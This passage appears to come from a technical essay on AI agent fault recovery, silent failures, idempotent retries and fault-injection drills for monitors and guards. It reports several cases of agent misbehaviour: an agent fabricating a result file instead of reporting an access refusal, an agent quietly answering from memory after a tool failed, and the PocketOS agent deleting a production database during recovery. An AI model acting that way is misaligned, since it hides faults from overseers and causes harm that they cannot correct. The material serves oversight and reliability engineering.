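The scoring in this experiment shows how easily a test can confuse whether the agent recovered with whether anyone learned of the fault. When a map tool failed, one agent told the user that it couldn't query the tool and offered to try another approach, but it scored zero. Another agent, asked about upcoming AI conferences, lost access to its events tool and answered from memory. It scored 9.4 out of 10 for completing the task, although a model's memory of upcoming events may well be wrong.

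Gupta similarly counts recoveries. In tests with older models, agents with a simple loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and agents that also reflected on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could be due to chance. The figures don't show whether the agents reported any of these faults to the user.

A second route for information can also hide a fault. Some of Zhou and colleagues' teams sent the evidence directly to the deciding agent as well as through the checker. These teams succeeded in 53 per cent of runs with faults, against about 3 per cent for the others. But the share of all runs that failed silently hardly changed, so silent failures made up over half of the remaining failures. In a smaller test of teams with the extra route, an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97 per cent of the runs, yet the teams completed every task, so anyone looking only at the results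 would have concluded that the checker worked.

Recovery is usually welcome, since customers want their bookings even when a server has crashed. It becomes dangerous when the operator doesn't know that the agent is relying on its last working alternative, or when someone put the obstacle there deliberately. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database while recovering from a credential mismatch.

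A harness could count both rejected calls and recoveries, and alert a person only if the total rises sharply or the agent switches to a different tool or credential after a refusal.

How the harness passes on an error also affects whether the agent reports it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept an error's content the same and changed how it reached the model. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's result, as it normally does, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases. When the harness restated the error in a note outside the tool's result, the same five almost always took the right action.

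Replacing a failed call with a note can make an agent less likely to stop when it should. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95 per cent of errors that it could not fix. When the harness replaced the failed call with a note that included advice to stop, the figure fell to 2 per cent. When the harness kept the failed call and added the same note in a new message after it, the figure was 100 per cent. A team that removes failed calls from the context to save space should therefore test whether its agent still stops after errors it cannot fix.

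Woo and colleagues also asked a coding agent to fetch data from a service that refused access. In 12 runs with ordinary error messages, the agent reported the problem seven times and made up a result file five times. With the added note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. The test was small, with six tasks and two models, but a made-up file is harmful enough to be worth testing for before any deployment.

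### When nobody knows whether the action happened

The advice to retry a temporary error can cause harm. Suppose the agent sends a $70 refund and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, so trying again could pay the customer twice, and giving up could leave them without the money.

An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, while paying a refund is not. A payment service can make refunds safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the caller retries. The service pays the refund on the first request with that key and treats any later one as a repeat.

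Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how far this protection goes. The experiment used recorded responses from two models, so it measured what the harness did with a tool call and not what a model would have chosen to do next. The most complete harness worked like this:

1. It wrote the intended action to a permanent ledger before doing anything.
2. It sent the request with an idempotency key.
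3. It saved evidence of the result and marked the action as complete.
4. After a crash, it asked the outside service whether each unfinished action had taken effect. If the service couldn't tell, it left the action marked as unresolved.

Xu then crashed the harness at chosen moments or delivered requests twice. Three simpler harnesses, without the keys or the fourth step, each repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, while the complete harness never did.

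When Xu removed only the fourth step, the harness still repeated no actions. But in all 100 trials where it crashed just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened, which it could always do with the fourth step in place. An idempotency key makes it safe to send the request again, but a person or program still has to send it.

A check in the outside service also helped. When the service changed a case's status only if the current status was the expected one, even the simplest harnesses never changed it twice, because the second request failed the check. The check is a precondition of the kind Meyer described.

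The extra safety slowed the complete harness to about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu prevented it from saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Leaving actions unresolved is reasonable for payments, provided they reach a person who can look them up. The trials all reused 24 cases and a service that Xu had built, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

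### A drill for the guards

These studies mostly test agents, but a team can test the guards around an agent the same way, by breaking one guard at a time and checking that the right person hears about it. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends injecting faults at least once a month and writing down beforehand which results are acceptable.

Suppose the shop with the $100 refund limit runs such a drill. It sets up a second copy of its agent with a test customer and a dummy payment service, so no real money can move. Everything else, including the harness, the alert system and the list of people on call, matches the live deployment. The time limits below are examples.

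| What the team breaks | Expected signal | Time limit | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the refund limit from the agent's context | An alert to the owner, naming the missing rule and the waiting call | Before the next refund call runs | The call runs, or the owner gets no alert |
| Crashes the gate that checks refunds | A refusal, and an alert that the gate is down | Refusal before the call runs; alert within 1 minute | Any refund goes through, or the agent alone learns of the refusal |
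| Blocks the heartbeat | An alert about the missing heartbeat | 3 minutes | No alert, or the agent can still make a payment after 3 minutes |
| Sends a serious alert at 3 am on a Sunday | The person on call acknowledges it and stops the agent | 5 minutes to acknowledge, 10 to stop | Nobody responds in time, or the agent makes any request after 10 minutes |

In the first test, the team should judge the guard, not the agent's behavior. Chen found that agents often obey a rule even after losing it, so a team that only watched for a forbidden refund could pass the test without a guard. If the harness normally restores a missing rule, the team should run the test twice, first to check that the harness records the repair, and then with the repair blocked to see whether the agent stops.

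For the second test, the team should request a small refund that the rules allow. A working gate would approve it, but if it goes through while the gate is down, the gate has failed open. Besides crashing the gate, the team should also make it hang, and make it return a verdict that the harness can't read, as in Wang's study.

The third test should block the heartbeat while the agent keeps working. This failure is harder to spot than a complete shutdown, which other monitoring would probably detect. If the heartbeat controls a lease, as described earlier, the agent's permission to make payments should expire even if nobody reads the alert.

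An acknowledgement is not enough to pass the last test, as OpenAI's September alert showed, so the team should count the requests the agent makes after the order to stop. If the harness pauses the agent automatically because nobody responded, the fail-safe has worked but the alert has failed. This test is also worth running when the usual staff are on leave, as they were at Citigroup.

The person on call shouldn't know the date of a drill, or the test will measure how they behave when they expect one. They should know that drills happen, and a colleague who knows the date should watch for real alerts during the drill. If there were too many drills, people would start to assume that the next alert is also a drill.

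The team also needs to know afterwards which faults it caused. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that marks each injected fault in the record of the run, so that an engineer can compare that run with a normal run of the same task. The model must not see these marks, because it might recognise the test. When the researchers delayed a single model call by one second in a team of programming agents, the whole job took 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was 14 seconds, so a few runs account for much of that average. Even so, the slowdown is a good reason to start with a test customer.

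At least some tests need to cover the whole sequence. If detection, alert delivery, the person's response and the halt each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, all four will work together only 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

A few successful drills are also weak evidence that failures will be noticed. By the 3/n rule of thumb, twelve consecutive monthly passes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 25 per cent. A script can crash the test gate every night, which would bring that limit below 1 per cent within a year if every test passed. Nobody can reasonably wake a colleague that often, so the human part of the system will always be the least tested.

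### Faults that nobody thought to inject

A drill tests only the faults on its list, and even a carefully researched list has gaps. Iannillo and colleagues did not inject shortened or partly missing results, although missing content caused most of the silent failures in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Bug reports are a poor guide to silent faults, because people report what they notice. Iannillo and colleagues did list intermittent faults but injected very few of them, as 1,896 of the 1,905 injected faults were permanent.

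Fault injection can miss failures that need a combination of events. Across the five systems that Yuan and colleagues studied, 77 per cent of failures required more than one event, and the order usually mattered. With 20 possible events, there are 6,840 ways to arrange three different ones in order (20 × 19 × 18), which is too many for a team to try, especially if each takes hours to set up. Two of the systems were part of Hadoop, whose developers already had a tool for injecting errors, so the Hadoop failures in the study were probably ones the tool had missed. Yuan and colleagues also found that 38 per cent of failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. A short drill would miss these, much as Yue's small test inbox never triggered compaction.

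A pass also applies only to the deployment as tested. A new model, a longer prompt or a change to the on-call list can invalidate the result, so the team should repeat the affected tests after each change. A drill can't measure how often the agent will break a rule, because the team causes the breach.

Guards that check outcomes reduce the problem because the team can test them without guessing what might cause a failure. Knight's engineers would have had little reason to rehearse the incomplete update that revived Power Peg, but they could have pushed a test account past its $2 million limit. The orders would have kept going out, and Knight would have learned before August 2012 that the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop them.
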